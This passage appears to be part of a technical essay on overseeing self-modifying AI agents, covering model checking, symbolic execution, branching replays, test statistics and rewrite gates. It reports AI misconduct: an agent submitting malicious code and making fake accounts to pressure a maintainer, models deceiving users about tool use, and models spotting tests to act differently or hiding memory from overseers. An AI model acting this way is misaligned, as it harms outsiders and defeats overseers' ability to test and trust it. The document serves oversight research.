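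| Ordinary rules | Modifying rules | Direct method | Translation, then standard checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.07 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| 110 | 4 | 0.34 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 2,059 | 7 | 0.86 seconds | 5.4 hours |
| 10,180 | 16 | 3.6 minutes | 25 days for the translation, after which the checker failed |

The direct method is clearly better, but it is still exponential in the worst case because each head includes a phase. The systems in the test had at most 16 modifying rules, and an agent that can edit any line of its harness would need far more.

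They also applied the method to 892 malicious programs and 19 harmless ones from Windows XP, using formulas that described typical attacks. For instance, F (call GetModuleFileNameA ∧ F (call RegSetValueExA)) is true of a program that looks up the location of its own file and later writes to the Windows registry, usually so that Windows will start it at every boot. The tool flagged all 892 malicious programs and none of the harmless ones. When the researchers treated the self-modifying instructions as ordinary ones, it flagged none of the malicious programs.

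The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used versions of the programs whose malicious behaviour was unreachable without self-modification, so the zero was certain in advance. They also tested only nineteen harmless programs, so the rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%. The comparison with commercial scanners is more informative. Touili and Ye's tool detected all 205 newly generated samples with self-modifying code, while the scanners detected between 1.4% and 82.4% of them.

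### Questions about possibility, and several processes at once

The LTL method can't check whether rewrites are reversible, because that requirement, AG EF ruleA, needs CTL. *CTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2020) reduces CTL checking to another emptiness problem, for *alternating* systems, in which a run can split into branches that must all succeed. The two-phase agent fails the reversibility requirement because no rule can restore r₁ after c removes it.

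Agents often start helper agents that work at the same time. *LTL Model Checking of Concurrent Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Zhangeldinov, 2025) extends the LTL method to programs that start new processes, each with its own phase. In its opening example, a loop that looks harmless overwrites two of its own instructions on its first pass with a call to fork, the Linux function that copies a running process. From then on, the program copies itself endlessly.

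No algorithm can check every LTL formula that relates two concurrent processes with stacks, even if the program never starts a new process. Touili and Zhangeldinov therefore allow a separate formula for each process but none that connects them. An overseer could use their method to check whether each helper asks before it deletes, but not whether one helper might delete a folder while another is copying it.

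New processes must also satisfy their formulas, and so must any processes they start. The algorithm begins with every process the program could start and removes any that can't satisfy its own formula. It then removes any that can satisfy its formula only by starting a removed process, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

The direct method took 13 minutes and the translation took 42 hours in one test with three kinds of process, each with 129 ordinary rules and two modifying ones. But the direct method took nearly 16 hours on a single process with 81 ordinary rules and eight modifying ones, so the running time depends heavily on the number of possible rewrites. The tool also recognised three pieces of real or adapted malware, including a variant of the Mirai botnet. The Paris computer science laboratory IRIF has put a demonstration of a CTL version online, *CTL Model Checking SM-DPNs*.

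### Questioning a program about one decision

Model checking suits questions about long runs. An overseer who wants to know why a program made a particular decision, and what it would have decided in a different situation, can use *symbolic execution*. This technique runs the program with symbols in place of some inputs, follows every branch that remains possible, and records the conditions for taking each path.

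Suppose a rewrite adds an exception to the maintenance agent's harness, so that the agent deletes a folder without asking if it is smaller than 10 megabytes and nobody has opened it for a year. Symbolic execution finds one path on which the agent deletes without asking, along with the two conditions that lead to it. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then looks for a folder that meets both conditions and is also the only copy of something. It would find one immediately, such as a 4-megabyte folder that nobody has opened for 400 days. A tester might need many attempts to find such a folder.

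*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for investigating accidents that builds on this combination. Its tool, *soid*, is also described in a separate paper. An investigator takes the moment of decision from the log, lets some of the recorded values vary, and uses *soid* to query the program about a particular behaviour.

Let φ describe the situations that the question allows, F the situation that actually occurred, Π the conditions that symbolic execution collected from the code, and β the behaviour. There are two kinds of counterfactual query:

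- Would the program have done β? The solver checks that (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is true for all values.
- Might the program have done β? The solver checks that φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β is true for some values.

The term ¬F excludes the actual situation, so what actually happened can't settle a question about what else could have happened. If a "would" query fails or a "might" query succeeds, the solver returns a concrete example, which the investigator can use to choose the next question.

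The main test case is a collision at a crossroads. A self-driving car without the right of way drove on because it saw another car signalling a right turn. The other car went straight ahead and the two collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car in a simulator, all with the same surrounding code. They rewarded a "standard" car for speed and penalised it heavily for crashes, rewarded an "impatient" car only for speed, and rewarded a "pathological" car mainly for crashing.

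All three cars drove on in the recorded situation, so the log alone can't distinguish them. The investigator first asks whether the car would still have gone if the other car had given a different signal. The next question also varies the other car's position:

| Car | With any turn signal | With any signal and a range of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sometimes stays | Sometimes stays |
| Impatient | Always goes | Always goes |
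| Pathological | Always goes | Sometimes stays |

The answers distinguish the three cars. The impatient car goes regardless of what the other car does. The pathological car ignores the signal but waits in some positions, which is consistent with luring other cars into its path. Waiting doesn't prove that it is luring them, but the solver also returns a position in which the car waits, so the investigator can consider whether a careful driver would have waited there too.

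Questions about the signal took about 8 seconds each to answer. Adding a continuous range of positions raised this to between two and five minutes, because the program then had 19 possible paths instead of three. Adding a third car that didn't affect the decision doubled the time, even though the number of paths stayed the same.

This method covers the whole program, not only the part that learned from data. In another test, Judson and colleagues examined a program that predicts health risks with a decision tree. The tree was sound, but the code around it was written for kilograms and metres and was given pounds and inches, so the body mass index it calculated was far too low. An analysis of the tree alone would have missed this error. Much of an agent's behaviour also depends on the code around its model, and rewriting that code can introduce the same sort of fault.

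The method has other limits. It works only for programs that make no random choices. It holds the surroundings fixed while the program decides, so it can show that the car would have stayed put, but not that there would have been no crash. It also assumes that the code being examined is the code that ran, so the overseer of a self-modifying system has to keep every version and log which one made each decision.

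### Rewrites that nobody has listed

The main limit of all these methods is that they need a finite set of known rewrites and code that a tool can read. A self-modifying pushdown system can change its rules while it runs, but every rule it could adopt is in the model from the start. Even for ordinary malware, Touili and Ye first need a disassembler to work out what each instruction might write and where.

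A language model that edits its own harness is not limited to such a list. Its possible edits are finite in number, but there are far too many to check. If an edit can be 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and each token is one of 100,000, there are 10^5,000 possible edits. Rice's theorem also rules out a procedure that decides, for any program, whether it behaves acceptably. Pushdown systems avoid this limit only because they are much simpler than programs in general.

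Another approach, developed by Cai, Shao and Vaynberg in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), treats code as ordinary data in memory and uses logic to prove things about it. The proof relies on *invariants*, statements that are true every time the program reaches a certain point. In principle, an invariant such as "whatever is stored here never calls the delete command" can describe infinitely many pieces of code, so nobody needs to list them. However, Touili and Ye point out that a person has to write the invariants by hand. This may get easier as language models get better at writing proofs that a computer can check, but the overseer would still have to make sure that the invariants express what matters.

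The overseer is in a much better position if the edit already exists, because they can add the new code to the model, or run symbolic execution on it, before the edit takes effect. The result covers that edit but not any edits the new version later makes.

Weights are harder to check than code, even when the overseer has the exact file. A solver can in principle treat a neural network as a very long calculation. Judson and colleagues suggest using specialised solvers for this, but leave deep networks as an open problem. A network with only 1,000 units that can each be on or off has up to 2^1,000 paths, and large language models are far larger.

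Speed is one difficulty, and stating the question in a form that a solver accepts is another. The investigator of the car crash could write "the car moves" as a condition on one variable. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the agent helps with a harmful request", because the inputs and outputs are text and the same request can take endless forms. An overseer can face this difficulty even with complete access to the weights.

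### Treating the model as a component that may output anything

The overseer can still prove useful properties without predicting the model's output. They can assume that the model may output any text, and prove that the code around it prevents certain results.

For example, the redesigned delete command itself requires approval. When it receives a request to delete a folder, it checks for a current approval for that folder. If it finds one, it uses up the approval and deletes the folder. Otherwise it refuses. The overseer represents the agent's request by a symbol that can stand for any text, and uses the solver to search for a request that leads to a deletion without an approval. If the solver proves that there is none, the result applies to rule A, rule B, and every successor, whatever its prompt or weights. Symbolic execution needs an upper limit on the number of steps, so the command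 should also reject requests above a certain length.

This is an *over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do and usually more. If no run of the larger model breaks a safety property, no run of the real system does either. But a bad run in the larger model may be a false alarm. The usual remedy is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which Judson and colleagues describe as an inspiration for their method. It checks whether the real system could produce the bad run and, if not, adds just enough detail to the model to exclude that run and tries again. This usually fails with a language model because nobody can prove from the weights that the language model will never output a particular text, so the overseer has to change the surrounding code instead.

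The proof depends on the inventory. It assumes that the agent can't edit the delete command, create approvals or reach the files another way. If the agent can edit a script that runs with administrator rights, the proof is still correct about the delete command, but the agent can delete a folder without using that command. A sound over-approximation has to include the script, and the check will then correctly fail.

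Many properties can't be proved with this approach. "Any output" includes no output, so the overseer can't prove that the agent will finish its jobs. They also can't prove that its requests will be sensible, and the human will still miss some of the wrongful ones.

### The dispute over formal verification of AI

Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety could rest on proofs like these. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the strongest claim, that such systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both.

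Sceptics object that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model matches that world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered faults in the program, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. Their makers use formal methods for some components, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

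The sceptics also doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the threats that matter most. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting what it does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life.

Defenders reply that this misrepresents the more careful proposals, which concern narrower questions. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens does not require simulating the human body. Nor does proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a chip will stop working after a fixed time.

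The defenders are right about these examples because the properties concern what a machine does at its own boundary, such as accepting a request. The broader promise covers consequences further out in the world, and there the sceptics are right. Even the narrow guarantees depend on physical conditions, since somebody might open the machine and replace a part. Systems such as Li and colleagues' Lean agents already write proofs that a computer can check, and better AI will probably make proofs easier to produce, but that won't make the model of the world more accurate.

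The overseer can hope to prove that the maintenance agent never runs the delete command without a recorded approval, but no proof about the code can show that nobody will lose the only copy of a document, because that depends on what the person who approves deletions knows and notices.

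## Answering by running copies, or by asking the system

A proof about the surrounding code assumes the language model may output anything, so an overseer has to run the model to learn what it tends to output. One run shows only what the system did on that occasion, so a what-if query needs at least two copies that start from the same point and differ in one respect. Asking the system what it would do takes much less compute but is much less reliable.

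### Branching from a saved state

The procedure has five steps:

1. Stop the system at a chosen point and save its whole state.
2. Copy the saved state.
3. Change one thing in half of the copies.
4. Run every copy onwards.
5. Compare how often the two groups break the property.

Suppose the overseer wants to know what would happen if the maintenance agent adopted rule B at job 20. They save the state after job 19, make copies of it, put rule B into half of the copies and run them all to job 50. Then they count how many runs in each half include a wrongful deletion.

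Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, set out this method for small agents in grid worlds. They wrote the agent and its surroundings as four functions:

w_t = W(w_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, ω)

o_t = O(w_t, ω)

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, o_t, ω)

a_t = A(m_t, ω)

Here w is the state of the world, o is what the agent observes, m is its memory, a is its action, and ω is the random seed. Fixing ω determines everything else, so a simulator can rewind a run to any step and replay it exactly. Changing ω gives a new run, and changing w or m partway through gives a new branch with the same past.

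In their first experiment, an agent had to find a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. They trained one agent only in mazes where the type of floor, sand or grass, always matched the pill's location, and another with every combination of floor and location. In mazes with the usual pairing, both agents reached the pill at least 98.7% of the time, so an overseer with only those logs would have rated them equal. When the researchers moved the pill without changing the floor, the agent with varied training still found it 99.6% of the time. The other found it only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor.

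The saved state has to include the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. Déletang and colleagues point out that an agent can store information in its surroundings, for example by standing in a particular spot, and that nobody can detect this by watching. The maintenance agent could do something similar by renaming a folder. An overseer who copies only its instructions and notes would then be testing an agent without part of its memory. A snapshot of the whole machine is safer, and the inventory shows which other machines to include.

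### Randomness and the need for a placebo

Randomness will soon make two copies of the same agent behave differently, even if nobody changes anything. An overseer who runs the model on their own hardware can fix the random seed, but this helps only until the copies first produce different text. After that, the same random numbers apply to different choices. An outside supplier hosts the maintenance agent's model, so the agent's overseer probably can't fix the seed.

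The practical solution is to run each branch many times with fresh randomness. This answers an interventional query about what happens after a change at the saved state. Answering a true counterfactual query about the recorded run would also require abduction, which means inferring that run's unobserved random factors from its record.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this approach to test whether one model can repair another's failed run by changing a single action. The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. OpsWorld itself contains no randomness, so repeating the recorded actions restores any earlier state. The software also checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte.

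A model reads the failed run and picks a step and a replacement action. The original agent continues from there on its own, five times. As a control, it also continues five times from the same step with its original action. Canale and Soulis call this control a *placebo*, and the score is the difference:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the placebo

The placebo is needed because agents often recover by luck. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The same runs had succeeded only 3.5% of the time when restarted just before their first irreversible action. Selection may explain part of this gap, since the researchers kept only runs that rarely recovered from that point. Either way, an overseer shouldn't use the recovery rate measured at one step as the baseline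 for another.

Thirteen models were tested on 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven of the models replaced that email, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five under the placebo. Five runs per branch are too few to say much about a single case, because one success in five and three in five could easily come from the same underlying rate. The averages are more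 reliable because they cover 62 cases, but they still have a margin of about ten points either way.

### Where to branch

Branching just before the accident is often too late. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Branching very early gives the copies more time to diverge for unrelated reasons, so the overseer needs more runs to see the effect of the change.

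Several branching points can also work equally well. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount may repair the run. A successful repair therefore shows that changing that step would have helped, not that the failure began there.

The rewrites are the natural branching points for a self-modifying system. If a test run contains five rewrites and ends badly, the overseer can restore the state before each one and compare copies that accept it with copies that reject it. This can miss a cause if two rewrites were each enough to produce the failure, since the failure would still occur if only one were rejected. The overseer then has to reject them in pairs, which adds ten comparisons.

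Choosing where to intervene can be harder while a run is in progress. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs live, without knowing which would fail, and allowed each to replace one irreversible action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor than when it judged the same failures in hindsight. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so this may be a weakness of one model. An overseer who picks a monitor because it explains past failures well should still test it on live runs first.

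### How many runs

Suppose the overseer wants to show that a version makes wrongful deletions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent jobs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a version with p = 0.001 should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The overseer therefore needs about 3,000 jobs without a single failure. In general, n clean jobs bound the failure rate at roughly 3/n.

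This test is hard on acceptable versions too. Rule A has a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, so it would pass only 5% of the time. Even a version that is ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing a failure or two fixes this, but it takes more jobs:

| Failures allowed | Jobs needed | Chance of passing at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
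| 1 | about 4,740 | 5% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 5% | 97% |

The overseer has to choose a row before starting. An overseer who plans to allow no failures, sees one, and then continues to 4,740 jobs gives the version a second chance to pass, so the 5% no longer holds. Testing many rewrites in turn creates a similar problem, which calls for an error budget.

The calculation also assumes that the jobs are independent, which is a poor assumption for a self-modifying system. If the agent rewrites itself at job 200 of one long run, the remaining 2,800 jobs test a different version. It is better to treat a whole run of 50 jobs as the unit and start every run from the same saved state. The agent can then rewrite itself within a run without invalidating the statistics. The requirement was at least a 95% chance that 50 jobs contain no wrongful deletion. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the overseer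 needs 59 runs, all without a wrongful deletion, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. That is 2,950 jobs, almost the same number as before.

Comparing two branches takes a different calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each branch needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The overseer needs about 450 jobs per branch to distinguish rule B's 20 failures per 1,000 jobs from rule A's one per 1,000. If a rewrite only doubled rule A's rate to two per 1,000, the overseer would need about 23,500 jobs per branch. Running copies is therefore good for catching rewrites that make an agent much worse, but poor for catching small increases in a rare failure.

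The overseer can run fewer test jobs by branching where failures are possible. Only 2% of jobs contain a wrongful deletion, so the other 98% provide no information about whether the human catches one. If the overseer tests only jobs that contain one, they need to show that fewer than 5% get through, which keeps the overall failure rate below 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. That takes 59 jobs instead of 3,000. The saving depends on the 2% figure being correct and the other jobs being harmless. The 59 jobs should involve different folders, since repeating one job 59 times shows only how the agent and the human handle that folder.

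### Services that nobody can reset

A company can restore a server from a snapshot, but it can't undo sending an email or asking a colleague a question. Letting test copies take such actions for real would also risk the harm the overseer is trying to predict.

The usual solution is to replace the service with a stand-in. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation for testing customer service agents before release, in which tools that only read information could stay live, while tools that change something returned made-up responses in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed faults such as failed tool calls. But the stand-ins did not test side effects, delays or lasting changes, which is where a rewrite like rule B does its damage.

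A more realistic stand-in is a second language model that plays the service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built to replay its employees' coding sessions. This simulator had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of them.

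The new version can diverge from the record here too, so an overseer should note when each copy first requests something the record doesn't contain, and give less weight to what happens after that.

The human who approves the maintenance agent's deletions is especially hard to imitate. A language model standing in for that person might catch more or fewer than 95% of wrongful deletions, and wouldn't get tired after forty requests. The overseer could have the model approve a random 5% of wrongful requests. But to find out whether a new version's requests make people less careful, the overseer would have to show those requests to real staff, with the delete command disconnected.

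### Simulating a deployment before release

OpenAI's main experiment used branching on a much larger scale, with ordinary ChatGPT conversations as the saved states. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They then counted how often the new responses contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They used these counts as forecasts and checked them against real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

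For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests consist of real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. On the types of prohibited content where the simulation could be compared with these tests, it was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

Predicting the size of the change was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay as it was for the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

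To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had originally taken part in. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less from using an older model's conversations. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An overseer with limited time would therefore probably gain more from improving the copy of the environment than from collecting more recent logs.

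The simulation can't reveal failures that the old conversations don't trigger, and it will usually miss very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

A bigger problem for self-modifying systems is that the main experiment generated a single response per conversation, so nothing the model did could affect what it did later. An overseer of the maintenance agent would have to give each copy a long series of past jobs and let it keep its notes, scripts and rewrites from one job to the next. The old jobs may also stop being representative if a rewrite gives the agent new tools. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

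### Replaying the July 2026 incident

The most revealing replays so far followed an accident during testing. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

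That description raised the what-if query of whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. AISI announced its investigation of this and related questions in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room in its context window. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, Mythos 5 either resumed the task for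 up to 50 turns or answered direct questions. A language model imitated the outside services, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

With about four of the additions about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate of continuing in that situation is very likely above 88%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

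Six of the seven models in the main comparison attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Every continuation branched from a point where the attack was already prepared, so the results show how hard it was to stop a plan in progress, not how often the model would start one. To measure how often models start such attacks, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faces a cybersecurity challenge and has already failed at several approaches. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so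 in at most 1%.

A low rate can depend on the test environment. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason in its written reasoning was that practical obstacles were in the way. Opus 5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. An overseer should therefore expect GPT-5.5's rate to rise more than Opus 5's in an environment with fewer obstacles.

### Asking the model what it would do

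AISI's replays suggest that a model's answer to a question and its conduct during a long task are separate measurements. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers are still roughly right in most situations. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. They measured how often each model misbehaved in various situations and asked it to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that the predictions are useless for telling situations apart.

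| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

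The models seem to predict roughly how AI assistants behave in general, but little that is specific to themselves. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time for every subject. Models from the leading laboratories were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

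Promises are no more informative. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong or absolute commitment to following the rules in every run. After being pressured to break the rules, the models followed them in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of cases. These rates are high, but nobody could have used the promises to tell the models apart or to predict which runs would go wrong.

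Some evidence supports asking the system. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. Researchers dispute whether this kind of advantage comes from self-knowledge. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it, but critics replied that models are simply better at predicting whatever resembles them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training made two small models considerably better at predicting how they would respond to changed prompts, but each model learned to predict the other just as well from the same data.

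These findings conflict less than they seem to, because explaining a particular decision is easier than forecasting how often something will happen across many situations, and Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts. An overseer can use an explanation without trusting it, by testing it in an experiment. If the maintenance agent says it deleted a folder because nobody had opened it for a year, the overseer can restore the saved state, change the folder's last-opened date, and run the agent again to see whether it still deletes the folder.

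Self-modification makes forecasts even less useful, because the system may change between answering and acting. Training a model to predict its own behaviour better doesn't solve this. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so to some extent they had learned to describe how they behaved before training.

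### Asking a separate predictor

If another model can predict an agent at least as well as the agent can, the overseer might as well ask a model built for the purpose. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) under the name *Scientist AI*. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories:

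P(harm | action, data) = Σ_T P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T)

Here T is a theory and P(T | data) is its probability given the evidence. Suppose that under one theory the maintenance agent always asks before deleting, and under another it asks only while somebody is reviewing its logs. The first theory is 90% likely and predicts a wrongful deletion in 0.1% of unreviewed jobs. The second is 10% likely and predicts 2%. The weighted average is 0.29%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the less likely theory. A system that reported only the more likely theory would have put the risk at 0.1%.

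The question can describe a situation that hasn't happened, such as a new permission or a different rule, so this method can answer what-if questions without running the agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the predicted probability of harm is too high.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If the predictor forecasts an accident and the overseer therefore blocks the rewrite, the accident won't happen. A predictor trained on such outcomes would learn to report low risks for dangerous rewrites. The overseer should therefore ask what would happen if the rewrite went ahead and nobody acted on the answer.

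The strongest argument for the proposal is that a predictor with no stake in the outcome has no incentive to overstate how well the agent behaves. The main argument against it is that impartiality doesn't make predictions accurate. The outside model in Blandfort and Pawar's study was also impartial, but its average correlation was only 0.28. On one of the tests with tool-using agents it was −0.12, meaning its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. Scientist AI's predictions would need to be far better, and comparing them with the results of running copies would show whether they are.

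### Models that recognise a test

Running copies has its own weakness, because the model may behave differently when it can tell that it's in a test. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations, which is one of the best reasons to build tests from real records.

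A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so researchers also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Asking the model overstates the problem if it never uses this ability while working, and searching its reasoning understates the problem if it notices a test without writing that down.

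Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and that it recognises a share q of the test jobs. Only n(1 − q) of n jobs then provide any information about real use, so a clean result bounds the failure rate at about

3 / [n(1 − q)]

With q = 0.9, 3,000 clean jobs count as only 300, and the bound weakens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With q = 0.99, it weakens to 1 in 10. The bound tightens only in proportion to the number of jobs, so making the test harder to recognise is usually a better use of effort than running more jobs.

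Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same thing in the real incident and was wrong. A model that attacks whenever it believes its victims are simulated is dangerous if it forms that belief too easily. They make a partial exception for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so its 32% attack rate is harder to interpret than Mythos 5's 60%.

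Test recognition is most misleading when a model behaves well. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in AISI's scenarios, but they also showed far more awareness that the scenarios might be a test of alignment than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. An overseer comparing two versions of an agent could likewise mistake a rewrite that only made it better at spotting tests for one that made it safer.

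The overseer can check this by comparing how often each version recognises tests, as well as how often it fails. If a new version fails less often and recognises tests no more often, the improvement is more likely to be real. The overseer can also use branching to remove the clues one at a time and see whether failures return. For the maintenance agent, the clues might be a server with no recent email, or folders that all have the same creation date.

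A self-modifying agent can also carry what it learns about one test into later tests. If the maintenance agent writes in its notes that jobs on a certain server are exercises, every successor that inherits the notes will recognise those jobs as exercises. Restoring the saved state before each run removes such notes from the copies. The overseer should also search the notes and scripts for references to the test environment, such as a condition that applies only if the server's name begins with "test".

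## Checking each rewrite as it is proposed

Most of the methods described so far check versions that the overseer already has or can list. If the system adopts a different rewrite, the results no longer apply unless they depend only on the fixed layer, like the proof that the redesigned delete command requires approval.

For other properties, the overseer needs a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite before it takes effect. Checking a rewrite is easier than predicting it, because the rewrite already exists and the overseer can read, model or run it. But no gate for arbitrary programs can be both sound and complete, as a later section explains, so the overseer has to plan for mistakes. The overseer also has to keep the gate running for as long as the system keeps changing.

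### How small errors add up

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts one rewrite in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 rewrites is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The chance of at least one error is about 10% after 100 rewrites and over 99% after 5,000. An error rate that looks excellent for a single decision is therefore too high for a system that rewrites itself every hour.

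The errors also last. If the maintenance agent mishandles one job, the damage may end with that job, but if the gate accepts a bad rewrite, every later job runs under it and the next rewrite probably starts from it.

Errors are often not independent, because a gate with a blind spot will miss the same fault repeatedly. But whether or not the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of the chances for each decision. An overseer can use this rule, the *union bound*, to limit the overall chance of error by limiting the chance for each decision.

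### Error budgets

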